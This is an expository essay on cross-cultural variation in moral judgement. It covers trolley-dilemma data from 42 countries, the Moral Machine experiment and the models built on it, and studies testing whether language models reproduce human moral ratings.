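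Broad questionnaires about values have a related difficulty. Moral foundations theory traces moral judgement to concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues revised the theory's questionnaire using data from many countries. They split fairness into equality (equal shares) and proportionality (shares that match each person's contribution). They also found that the links between the foundations and people's other characteristics vary between populations. Researchers therefore can't assume that these concerns go together in Iran or Peru the way they do among Americans.

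People in a single society also disagree about which kind of fairness applies. In their comment on Curry and colleagues, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which two players earned money together, with one doing three times as much work as the other. The harder-working players thought a proportional split was fairer, while their partners preferred equal shares, though both would agree that fairness is good.

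### Three dilemmas in 42 countries

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) shows most clearly that people can share a pattern of judgements and still disagree about verdicts. The study used the Moral Machine, a website that mainly asked visitors about self-driving cars. Their answers to those questions sorted countries into clusters. The website also had a mode that presented three older dilemmas in ten languages. In each one, a runaway railway car is about to kill five people, and a man in blue can save them, but one other person will die.

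- In Switch, he can divert the car to a side track, where it will kill one person.
- In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the car saves them only because it hits one person and stops.
- In Footbridge, he can push a large person off a bridge into the car's path.

In Switch, the person's death is a side effect. In Footbridge, it is a means of saving the others, and the man has to use physical force. Loop doesn't require pushing anyone, and people find it hard to say whether the death is a means or a side effect. Visitors saw all three dilemmas in random order and chose what the man should do. Awad and colleagues kept the 70,000 people who answered all three and lived in a country with at least 200 such participants.

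In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice the one person in Switch, less willing in Loop and least willing in Footbridge. The country averages were 81, 72 and 51 percent. One would expect this order if people everywhere distinguish means from side effects and dislike using force on someone. Awad and colleagues think the order is more likely to come from basic cognitive processes than from cultural norms.

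Other samples support the ordering. Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, questioned 659 people in Russia, the United States, Britain and Canada. Both Russians and Westerners judged harm as a means less permissible than harm as a side effect, and harm involving physical contact less permissible than harm without contact. In an earlier project that Awad and colleagues discuss, people in 17 of 19 countries preferred acting in Switch to acting in Loop. The two exceptions had a median of only 39 people per dilemma, and neither difference was statistically significant.

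The ordering holds for the countries' averages, but not necessarily for everyone in a country. In a country with exactly the average rates, the 30-point gap between Switch and Footbridge could come from 30 percent of people, who would divert the car but not push the man. The other 70 percent could each give the same answer to both dilemmas. Some of them may still feel that pushing is worse, but a yes-or-no answer can't show that.

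Willingness to sacrifice varied substantially between countries, especially in Asia. Among countries with large samples, the gap between Switch and Loop was about the same, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied. Awad and colleagues conclude that culture strongly affects how people respond to Footbridge.

Suppose someone trains a model on moral judgements from country A until it reproduces that country's rates exactly, then uses it to describe country B.

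| Dilemma | Country A, and the model (percent) | Country B (percent) | Error in B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 88 | 70 | 18 |
| Loop | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| Footbridge | 60 | 33 | 27 |

The model gets the ordering right in both countries, but every rate it gives is wrong by at least 18 points for country B. A researcher who reported only the correlation would miss this and conclude that the model had transferred almost perfectly, because Pearson's *r* between its rates and country B's is 0.999. The model's majority verdicts would be right about Switch and Loop but wrong about Footbridge, since most people in B would not push the man.

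The same would happen with the 42 real countries. A model that gave one correctly ordered set of rates for all of them would get the order right everywhere, but its rates would be right only for countries whose own rates were close to them. With 200 participants, sampling error alone can move a rate near 50 percent by about seven points either way, so a small miss in the smaller samples might not be a real error. But no single set of rates can fit countries that differ by much more than that. The majority verdict on Footbridge almost certainly differs between countries too, because the average is 51 percent and the countries vary a lot around it.

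The published rates don't describe whole populations. Of the about 20,000 participants who filled in a survey about themselves, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32, and 73 percent had a college education. Older or less educated people might give quite different rates. The ordering seems less likely to depend on who took part, since it also appeared in the other samples.

The choice of countries can also mislead. Earlier researchers often compared the United States with China or Japan and found a large gap. Awad and colleagues found the same gap, but the United States is among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice one person to save several, while China and Japan are among the least willing in the East. A developer who tested a model in only those countries would overestimate how much East and West differ.

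A model might do better if it took facts about each society as input. Awad and colleagues looked at relational mobility, or how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. People who endorse sacrifice in these dilemmas tend to seem less trustworthy to others, and losing friends is worse where new ones are hard to find. Across the 23 countries with data, relational mobility had a correlation of 0.67 with the rate for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. It therefore accounts for 31 to 45 percent of the variation between countries, which is a lot for a single fact about a society but leaves more than half unexplained.

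The trend across the 23 countries may not hold outside the kinds of countries in the study, either. Winking and Koster (2021, *Small-scale utilitarianism*) report high acceptance of sacrifice among small farmers in Nicaragua. They describe small-scale societies as close-knit, with people mostly dealing with others they know well. This suggests that relational mobility is low there, and if so, the trend would have predicted low acceptance.

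### What counts as a difference

Whether results like these show agreement or disagreement depends partly on what counts as a difference. Experimental philosophers, who survey people's intuitions about philosophical questions, have argued about this. Knobe (2019), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, cited 30 studies in which patterns found in one group also appeared in others. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accused him of cherry-picking and listed 100 studies that report differences.

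Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, would count intuitions as unstable if one group tended to show one pattern and another group a very different one. He doesn't treat disagreement within a group as evidence of instability if other groups disagree in much the same way. His main example is whether people can have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything. In data from many countries, 47 percent of participants said yes and 53 percent said no, and the split didn't differ significantly between world regions.

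Knobe gives another example, about names. Suppose John has heard only that Gödel proved a certain theorem, but Gödel actually stole the proof from a man called Schmidt. When John says "Gödel", is he talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who stole it? Early studies suggested that Westerners and East Asians answered very differently. When Knobe pooled the early and later data on this and similar stories, 56 percent of Western and 45 percent of Asian participants chose the thief or his equivalent. Knobe accepts that this difference is real but considers it small compared with the disagreement within each group.

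A short calculation supports him. Two Westerners picked at random would give different answers 49 percent of the time, and a Westerner and an Asian would do so 51 percent of the time, so knowing that two people come from different cultures barely helps predict whether they will disagree. But the majority answer differs between the two groups, so a model trained on Western majority labels would give the wrong label for the Asian participants, even though it would be only 11 points out if it reported percentages. For questions like this one, a model that ignores disagreement within a society misses much more of the variation in people's answers than one that ignores differences between societies.

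Stich and Machery count differences more generously. They list a study if it reports that intuitions vary with some characteristic of the participants, however small the effect. They don't give effect sizes, because the original researchers didn't always calculate them. They also use "demographic" broadly, to include personality, style of thinking and whether someone is a professional philosopher. The listed studies have more than 40 million participants in total, but 39.6 million of these took part in the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. Without the three largest studies, the total is about 93,000.

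In samples that large, even trivial differences are statistically significant. With 10,000 people from each of two countries and opinion evenly split, a difference of 1.4 percentage points is enough to be significant. So the length of the list doesn't measure how much people differ, though the list does show that Knobe's 30 studies were not the whole literature. Stich and Machery add that, as far as they know, nobody has published an attempt to repeat the cross-cultural and developmental studies he relied on.

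The same study can be used as evidence of both difference and stability. One of the hundred studies is a survey of about 1,000 people each in the United States, Russia and China, listed because Chinese participants answered the trolley dilemmas differently. According to Awad and colleagues, Chinese participants were less willing to sacrifice one person to save others in all three dilemmas, but people in all three countries preferred acting in Switch to acting in Loop. By Knobe's standard, that shared pattern is evidence of stability.

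In a later reply, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe himself points out that the same data can show both a significant difference and a surprising similarity. He discusses a study of whether people think a leader brings about a side effect intentionally. Americans tend to say yes if the side effect is harmful and no if it is helpful. In some Pacific societies, where the story was about a high chief, people did not follow this pattern, and in some places it was reversed. When the researchers replaced the chief with a commoner, participants in Samoa and Vanuatu became much less inclined to call the helpful side effect intentional. Knobe concludes that these participants have much the same idea of intentional action as Americans but differ in their deference to chiefs.

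That explanation is good, and it matters to anyone studying the concept of intention, but it doesn't help a model predict what Samoans would say about a chief. A model that applied the American pattern would be wrong whatever the source of the difference.

Most of Knobe's examples are also about topics such as knowledge, free will and reference. Knobe suggests that culture may have little effect on these intuitions because people hardly ever discuss such questions with their children, but often talk to them about morality and religion. If he is right, moral judgements probably vary more than the intuitions he reviews, and his evidence of stability is weakest for the judgements that crowd-trained models predict.

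### When a description can leave the differences out

"Half of people would push the man" may be true of an average over 42 countries and false of nearly every one of them. A model of human morality would therefore have to give different answers for different societies wherever the rates differ by more than the error its makers are willing to accept. It would also have to show the disagreement within each society, which for some questions is much larger than the disagreement between societies. A model trained on judgements from one country could meet this standard only for questions on which researchers had already found that the rates hardly differ between societies.

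A narrower claim is that a model captures the structure that moral judgements share across societies, such as the ordering of Switch, Loop and Footbridge, or the fact that people think better of helping kin than of neglecting them. Differences in rates don't count against this claim because it isn't about rates, and training data from one country could be enough to build the model. The makers would have to limit its output to that shared structure. It could tell users that people generally find pushing the man worse than diverting the car, but not that pushing him is wrong.

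A model's makers would still need evidence from other societies that the structure is shared, because data from one country can't show that. Before 2016, a psychologist might well have said that the difference between deliberate and accidental wrongs matters everywhere, with plenty of support from industrialised countries. Researchers should test such a claim in societies where there is some reason to think it will fail.

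## The Moral Machine and the models built on its answers

The Moral Machine website mainly asked people about self-driving cars, though it also gathered answers about runaway railway cars from 42 countries. In the self-driving scenarios, a car's brakes fail, and it will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report 39.61 million of these decisions, made by 2.3 million users in 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Some of these researchers, and others, have used the answers to build models of moral judgement.

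### How the website measured preferences

The published data cover June 2016 to December 2017. Users judged accidents in sessions of 13. For each accident, the software drew two groups of one to five characters from a set of 20 that included a girl, an old man, a female doctor, a homeless person and a cat. One accident in each session was completely random. The other twelve were about species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, two for each. The software also randomly varied three other factors: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine factors allow about 26 million different accidents.

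Awad and colleagues measured a factor's effect as the probability that users spared a group with one characteristic minus the probability that they spared a group with the opposite one, averaged over everything else that varied. For age, the difference was 0.49. Every accident about age sets a younger group against an older one, so a difference of 0.49 means users spared the younger group about 74.5 percent of the time. The other factors varied at random, so older people crossed illegally about as often as younger people, and a preference for law-abiding pedestrians could not distort the age effect.

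The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also showed weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

An age effect of 0.49 could mean that everyone moderately favours the young, or that 49 percent of users always spare the young while the other 51 percent ignore age.

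### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They put the effects on a common scale, so that each factor counted equally, and had a clustering program group the countries with the most similar results. This produced three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
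- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French ties.

The clusters differed mainly in how much weight people gave to each factor. The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had an especially strong preference for sparing women and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

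Clustering programs will sort countries into groups even if the differences between them are mostly noise, so the clusters need support from outside the data. They do broadly match a cultural map based on other surveys. Across 72 countries, those that differed more from the United States culturally also tended to differ more from it in their Moral Machine answers (correlation 0.49). The same clusters appeared among users who relied on the pictures and never opened the written descriptions, so translation is unlikely to have caused them.

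### Can 40 million decisions make up for self-selection?

About 586,000 users, a quarter of the total, gave information about themselves. Only 27 percent of them were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza recall that they launched the website as a companion survey to a paper published the same day, and that it crashed within thirty minutes. People later made reaction videos about it. Those who find a website this way and choose to answer its dilemmas are unlikely to be typical of their countries.

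To check how much this matters, Awad and colleagues compared their American users with a large official survey and found that the users were younger and more often male than the population. When they reweighted the answers to match the population's gender, age, income and education, the effects kept their direction and order, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. Among all users who gave personal details, these characteristics and political and religious views made little difference to the answers. For instance, both men and women preferred to spare women.

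This is good evidence that the shortage of women and older people did not produce the main American results. It doesn't rule out other kinds of self-selection, because demographic weights can't correct for whatever else draws people to such a website. The check also covers only the direction and order of the effects, and a description of Americans would need the size of those effects too.

Collecting millions of answers does not correct for self-selection. Suppose that half of a country's adults would spare group A and half would spare group B, but those who would spare A are 10 percent more likely to visit the website. The visitors will then split 52.4 to 47.6. With 448,125 respondents, the size of the largest national sample, the margin of error would be about 0.15 points, but the result would be 2.4 points off. A random sample of about 440 people would typically get as close to the truth.

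Differences in who chose to take part are less likely to explain a strong preference than a weak one. If the population were evenly split, people who favour the young would have to be nearly three times as likely to take part as those who favour the old to produce the 74.5 percent who spared the young, which seems implausible. They would have to be only about 1.2 times as likely to produce a 55 to 45 split, which could easily happen.

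The figure of 233 countries and territories overstates the study's coverage, because it includes every place where at least one visitor made at least one decision. Of these, 103 had too few respondents for the cluster analysis. The smallest sample that Awad and colleagues kept had 101 people. If each completed one session, they judged about 200 accidents involving age, and the margin of error on that country's age effect would be about 0.12. Awad and colleagues plot the countries' age effects on a scale marked from 0.4 to 0.6, so in the smallest samples random error could be as large as most of the differences between countries.

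Wide coverage is more useful for comparing countries than for describing any one of them. If participants everywhere are similar young, educated men, a comparison between Japan and Brazil may be roughly right even though neither sample represents its country. Comparisons are less reliable for countries where few people have internet access, because users there probably differ more from the rest of the population. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the samples may not be representative and say that policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive.

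### One accident, three models

Suppose a car must hit either a girl crossing on red or an old man crossing on green. The model in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) estimates how likely a particular respondent is to save the girl. The system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) combines everybody's preferences into one instruction for the car. The model in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) estimates what share of all users would save her and shows which features of the accident produce that estimate. The three models need different kinds of evidence because the first describes individuals, the second a collective choice, and the third the factors behind judgement.

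### Kim and colleagues: persons and their groups

Kim and colleagues translate the characters into more general features, so that a female doctor counts both as female and as a doctor. Each respondent has a weight for every feature, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the weights for everyone it saves. If *U* is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, the probability that the respondent chooses to swerve is

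*P*(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*))

When the two outcomes are equally good, this is 50 percent. When *U* is 2, it is 88 percent.

Thirteen answers are too few to estimate a person's weights for 18 features. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the average weights of their group:

*w*ᵢ ~ Normal(*w*ᵍ, Σᵍ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the set of weights for person *i*, *w*ᵍ is the group's average, and Σᵍ describes how much members differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. The model estimates all of these at once. If a Dane spares the old in both of her accidents about age, a model fitted to her alone might predict that she will always do so. This model estimates that she probably cares less about youth than other Danes do, but it moves her weight only part of the way from the Danish average towards the value her own choices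 would give. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, the model can use a choice about one to predict a choice about the other.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues took samples of 4 to 128 users from a set of 10,000. They fitted the model to each user's first eight answers and used it to predict the remaining five. Its predictions became more accurate as the sample grew. A version that treated each user in isolation did not improve, because it couldn't use one user's answers to predict another's. This is evidence that other people's answers help to predict a person's own. But the test put all the sampled users into a single group whatever their country, so it doesn't show that the model can describe a country's norms. Kim and colleagues do estimate norms for Denmark, from 99 respondents, but only as an illustration.

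They also compared the model's predictions with how long 1,727 American respondents took to answer. People were slower on accidents where the predictions were less certain, which suggests the model captures something about how hard a choice is. However, accidents with many different characters also take longer to look at. If the predictions tend to be less certain for those accidents, the extra viewing time could explain part of the pattern.

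This model is the best suited to the spread test of those discussed so far, because it represents disagreement within a group instead of averaging it away. But it covers only the considerations that the website included. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that leaving out race and ethnicity is itself an ethical choice, and that the resulting system of values isn't culturally accurate. This is right as a point about description, though it may still have been wise not to ask about them. If race would have affected some people's choices, their recorded weights leave out part of how they judge, and no analysis of the existing answers can recover it.

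### Noothigattu and colleagues: a collective choice

Noothigattu and colleagues also give each person a set of weights, but they want to automate decisions. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 users, whom they call voters. For voter *i*, the probability of preferring outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

*P*(*x* over *z*) = Φ(**β**ᵢ · (*x* − *z*))

where **β**ᵢ is the voter's set of weights, *x* and *z* list the features of the two outcomes, and Φ converts the difference in value into a probability using the normal curve. They estimate the weights for each voter separately, average them over all voters, and have the car choose the outcome with the highest value on the average weights. They also prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once the weights have been averaged. Any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining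 support will include this outcome among its winners.

Noothigattu and colleagues' main result is an accuracy of 98.2 percent for choices between two outcomes, falling to 95.1 percent for choices among ten. This accuracy is how often the averaged weights pick the same winner as a simulated vote among the 1.3 million individual models, not how well the system predicts people. They explain that they could not compare the system with a real vote because nobody knows how all those users would have voted on a new accident.

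The averaged weights and the vote can produce different decisions when a minority has strong preferences. Suppose the value of swerving is 1 higher than the value of staying for 60 percent of voters and 2 lower for the other 40 percent. The formula gives the first group an 84 percent chance of choosing to swerve and the second group a 2 percent chance, so swerving wins the vote with 51 percent. But the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the system keeps the car on course. Such conflicts were evidently rare in the Moral Machine data.

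The models of individual voters are probably poor, because real users made only about 14 comparisons each. In a simulation with 20 voters, 30 comparisons per voter produced the right winner 84.3 percent of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues think that much of the error cancels out over so many voters. That is reasonable for random errors, but not for a bias in who took part. Every user also counts equally, so a country with many users has far more influence on the average than a country with few, whatever their populations.

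They describe a later project in which these problems are smaller. A charity in Pittsburgh used the same approach to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many made up to 100 comparisons, and the models trained on their answers predicted about 90 percent of their choices. These voters came from the groups that the decisions would affect, whereas society never chose the Moral Machine's users to represent it.

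*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad described the experiment's purpose as purely descriptive, yet three of its authors, including Awad, also proposed a voting system that would use the answers to automate decisions. Awad and colleagues wrote in 2018 that policymakers need not follow public opinion, and noted that a German ethics commission had ruled out distinctions based on age, which most of their users made. The voting system, by contrast, would make such distinctions unless the law forbade them. Noothigattu and colleagues justify the system on normative rather than descriptive grounds, arguing that there is no agreed set of ethical principles to use instead.

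### Agrawal and colleagues: the factors behind judgement

Agrawal and colleagues wanted a model that people could read and that predicted about as well as a neural network. They used the 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. Their starting model, which has 22 adjustable numbers, adds up a value for each character saved, then applies one penalty if saving the group requires the car to swerve and another if the group is crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers on the same decisions.

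Agrawal and colleagues found that the usual way to improve the simple model, looking for the accidents where its predictions are furthest from the data, can be misleading. In the accident with the largest error, the car is heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 responses, 99.4 percent chose to kill the people, compared with only 11 to 26 percent in 44 similar accidents. The network, which was trained on all the accidents together, predicted 17 percent. Agrawal and colleagues treat the odd result as noise. Ordinary chance could not produce a gap this large, so the cause was more likely a software fault or somebody clicking repeatedly, and in either case a model would describe people better by ignoring the result.

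Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for accidents where the simple model disagreed with the network. In many of these, the car would hit a person crossing illegally unless it swerved into an animal crossing legally. The simple model added the two penalties together and predicted that most users would let the person die. In one case it predicted 70 percent, while the network predicted 27 percent and the actual figure was 30 percent. They added a rule that favours humans over animals whatever else is true, then repeated the process with other errors.

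| Model | Choices predicted correctly (percent) |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0 |
| Values for the characters only | 71.9 |
| Both | 75.6 |
| Both, after four rounds of added rules | 76.8 |
| Neural network | 76.8 |
| Most common choice in each accident | 80.4 |

The last row shows the approximate upper limit on accuracy. Someone who knew the most common answer to every accident would still be wrong about one decision in five, because people disagree. A model could not get far above 80 percent without information about who was answering, so an accuracy of 76.8 percent is much better than it looks. Neither model has that information, so both describe how users answered on the whole and treat differences between Japan and Brazil in the same way as differences between neighbours.

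Agrawal and colleagues then tested three of the patterns they had found in preregistered experiments with 2,086 new participants from Mechanical Turk. Nearly all the predicted differences appeared. Participants were less willing to save a criminal over a dog than to save other people over a dog, by 11 to 28 percent depending on the comparison. They mostly excused children for crossing illegally, but less so when an adult was with them. When there was no crossing signal, they tended to give athletes and women the benefit of the doubt, but not overweight people or men.

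This is stronger evidence for the considerations test than Delphi's makers offered, because the researchers predicted how specific changes would affect people's choices and then checked with a different pool of people. The explanations are less certain. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people see children as not fully responsible for breaking the law, but their experiment shows only the pattern, not the reason for it. The workers also judged the same kind of accident, so the results don't show whether the factors matter in the same way in other situations.

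### A choice that leaves out equality

All three models depend on the answer options that the Moral Machine website offered. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) interprets the results as public support for favouring the fit and wealthy and sacrificing people who are old, overweight or homeless. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, doubt that people want this. They argue that the website made users choose between lives and so could not easily reveal a preference for treating people equally.

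Bigman and Gray surveyed 2,352 people in samples chosen to resemble the American and British populations in age, gender and ethnicity. One group had to choose, for each factor separately, which kind of person a self-driving car should kill to save the other. A second group could also choose to treat both kinds equally. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the extra option is the only likely cause of a large difference between the groups.

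The question about men and women shows how much the options matter:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose whether to save women or men | 87.7 percent save women |
| The same, with the option of treating both equally | 97.9 percent treat both equally |
| The same, with the option reworded as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering gender | 92.6 percent ignore gender |

A model that always answered "save women" would be right 87.7 percent of the time about the first group and at most 2.1 percent of the time about the second. Both groups came from the same populations and were asked about the same two kinds of people. A developer who saw only the first group's answers could train a model with high held-out accuracy and report that the public wants cars to favour women.

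The forced choices also help show whether self-selection skewed the Moral Machine's results. Bigman and Gray report that their first group closely reproduced the overall results, even though it resembled the general population much more than the website's users did. For Britons and Americans at least, the missing option seems to have been a bigger problem than the unusual sample.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's answer options. The first two mention killing, and "treat equally" doesn't. That option could just as accurately be called killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive. They note that when Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. But on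 gender it fell only from 97.9 to 92.6 percent, and large majorities still wanted cars to ignore fitness and social status. The wording therefore affects the size of the result, but can't explain most of it. In the second study, however, 53.1 percent wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over those who break it.

Awad and colleagues also argue that users of the website could have ignored a factor by deciding on other grounds, and that if millions had ignored age, its effect would have disappeared. But it would have disappeared only if nearly everyone had ignored age, since an effect of 0.49 is possible even when half the users do. An effect of that size does count against the view that a very large majority ignored age. About 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's second group wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. If 80 percent of the website's users had ignored age and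 the rest had always spared the young, the effect would have been only 0.2. Either the website's users cared more about age than the people in the survey, or people who endorse equality as a rule still favour the child when they see a particular accident.

The reply adds evidence from the website, where some users saw a slider for each factor after their 13 decisions and could set it to favour one side or treat both equally. Among 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, but not for species, number, age or obeying the law. These results agree with Bigman and Gray about gender and fitness but not about age. They aren't fully independent of the forced choices, though, because each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on those choices, and people tend to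 leave such settings close to where they find them.

The clearest conflict was over social status. Users who had tended to save executives over homeless people in the accidents mostly set the slider to treat them equally. Awad and colleagues think the accidents may have revealed a bias that users would not want anyone to act on. The forced choices are good data for a psychologist who wants to describe that bias. But if morality is a code that people endorse, the slider settings are closer to it. The voting system was trained only on the accidents, so it would presumably have a car favour the executive, even though most of these users chose equal treatment when they had the option.

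## Language models as stand-ins for people in many cultures

The models built on Moral Machine answers describe the visitors to one website. It is harder to say whom general language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, describe. Developers first train them to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and then train them further on sample answers and feedback from raters. Sermons, court reports and quarrels on r/AmITheAsshole may all affect how such a model answers a moral question, and nobody knows in what proportions. The raters are also hard to treat as a sample, because they approve or reject the model's replies instead of giving their own moral judgements.

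The pool claim therefore doesn't refer to a definite pool of people. Researchers have instead compared the models' answers with those of particular groups, and some have suggested that a model could stand in for participants in psychology studies. A psychologist who uses a model in place of American participants is making a population claim, because the results are useful only if the model describes Americans.

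### A correlation of 0.95

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings with people's. The researchers gave the model 16 example scenarios and had it rate 464 others, which ranged from shouting at a waiter or taking somebody else's parking space to pulling a person out of the path of a car. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings. The researchers also checked that the model had not memorised the scenarios. GPT-3.5 did better than Delphi, as GPT-4 later did among English-speaking volunteers in the 87-country study.

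Dillion and colleagues took their scenarios and human averages from five published papers and recruited no participants themselves. They compared groups only by gender and age, and only in one of the five datasets, where every correlation was above 0.93. Their result therefore provides no evidence about other cultures. They expect such models to be most accurate about Western English speakers, and say that a model cannot represent people whose cultures are missing from its training text, such as the Hadza of Tanzania.

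The correlation also depends heavily on the scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had new American participants rate 30 of them from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The average ratings fell into two groups, with fourteen acts at −1.96 or lower and sixteen at 2.40 or higher. The first row below is their result for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The other rows are calculated from their published averages.

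| Compared with people's average ratings | *r* |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all 30 acts | 0.99 |
| A program that can only answer "good" or "bad", all 30 acts | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini, the 14 bad acts | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini, the 16 good acts | −0.09 |

A program that did nothing but correctly label each act good or bad would do as well as the language model. Among the good acts, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had almost no relation to people's. These two results are rough because there are so few acts, but they suggest that the 0.99 correlation mostly reflects the model's ability to tell good acts, such as rescuing a kitten, from bad ones, such as whipping a pony. The full set of 464 scenarios probably has more mild cases, so this effect should be weaker there.

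GPT-3.5's judgements differed from people's on some harder cases. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suggest that models have trouble when intuitions conflict, as loyalty and good sportsmanship do in the first case, and avoiding harm and protecting one's comrades do in the second. A few such cases hardly affect a correlation over 464 scenarios, but they are the ones moral psychologists are most likely to study.

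A high *r* can also occur when a model is wrong on most items. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with ratings from 940 people (Ohio State University, *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment*, 2026). The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts too high and bad acts too low.

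### When the wording or the context changes

Schröder and colleagues also reworded each of their 30 scenarios slightly to change its meaning. In one original, a man cuts off an elder's beard to shame him, and in the new version he does it to shave him. They recruited 400 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each person either the originals or the new versions. They kept the answers of the 374 who passed an attention check. Four models rated both sets, including Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama model further trained on about 10 million answers from psychology experiments.

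| Rater | *r* with people, original wording | *r* with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of cutting off the beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. People disapproved of a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35), while the model rated it 3.81, nearly the same as its rating for a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning.

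That conclusion is too broad to draw from four models that much stronger ones have since replaced. Some of the new items are also very odd (in one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten), and it is unclear what their ratings measure. The correlations would probably have fallen somewhat even with a better model, because people's average ratings for the new items no longer form two clumps. But the item on rightfully convicted prisoners is an ordinary one, and the model made a large error on it that nobody could have predicted from the correlation of 0.99.

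Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made more natural changes and tested 22 models, some of them newer. They started from dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule might do some good, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. They then either spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Most of the resulting shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule.

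People's judgements shifted in the same direction as the models'. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, support for breaking the rule rose by about 12 points when family was involved, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 8 when the benefits were explicit. Most of the models reacted most strongly to the benefits. This is mixed evidence on the considerations test, since the models respond to the same features as people but give them different weights. A model with human-like answers to the unmodified dilemmas would still mispredict how people respond when family is involved.

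Sauter and Schirmer also report that even when models agreed with people on the original dilemmas, their judgements often did not shift on the same dilemmas as people's did. This finding is less secure. If the participants were spread evenly over the four versions of a dilemma, about 33 saw each one. The typical sampling error in the shift for a single dilemma would then be about 12 points, as large as the average shift, so even a perfect model would correlate poorly with the measured shifts.

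### Where people disagree

Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that a language model "can act as only a single participant" because it tends to reduce many people's judgements to the most common one. The loss of variation can be large. In the 30 scenarios, people's ratings of a reworded act had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 2.2 points, compared with about 0.2 for ten repeated answers from GPT-4o-mini.

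Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, gave GPT-3.5 the materials from 14 psychology studies. They could not analyse six of the studies because GPT-3.5 answered nuanced questions, including ones about moral philosophy, as if there were a single correct answer across repeated runs. In the other eight, GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the original results.

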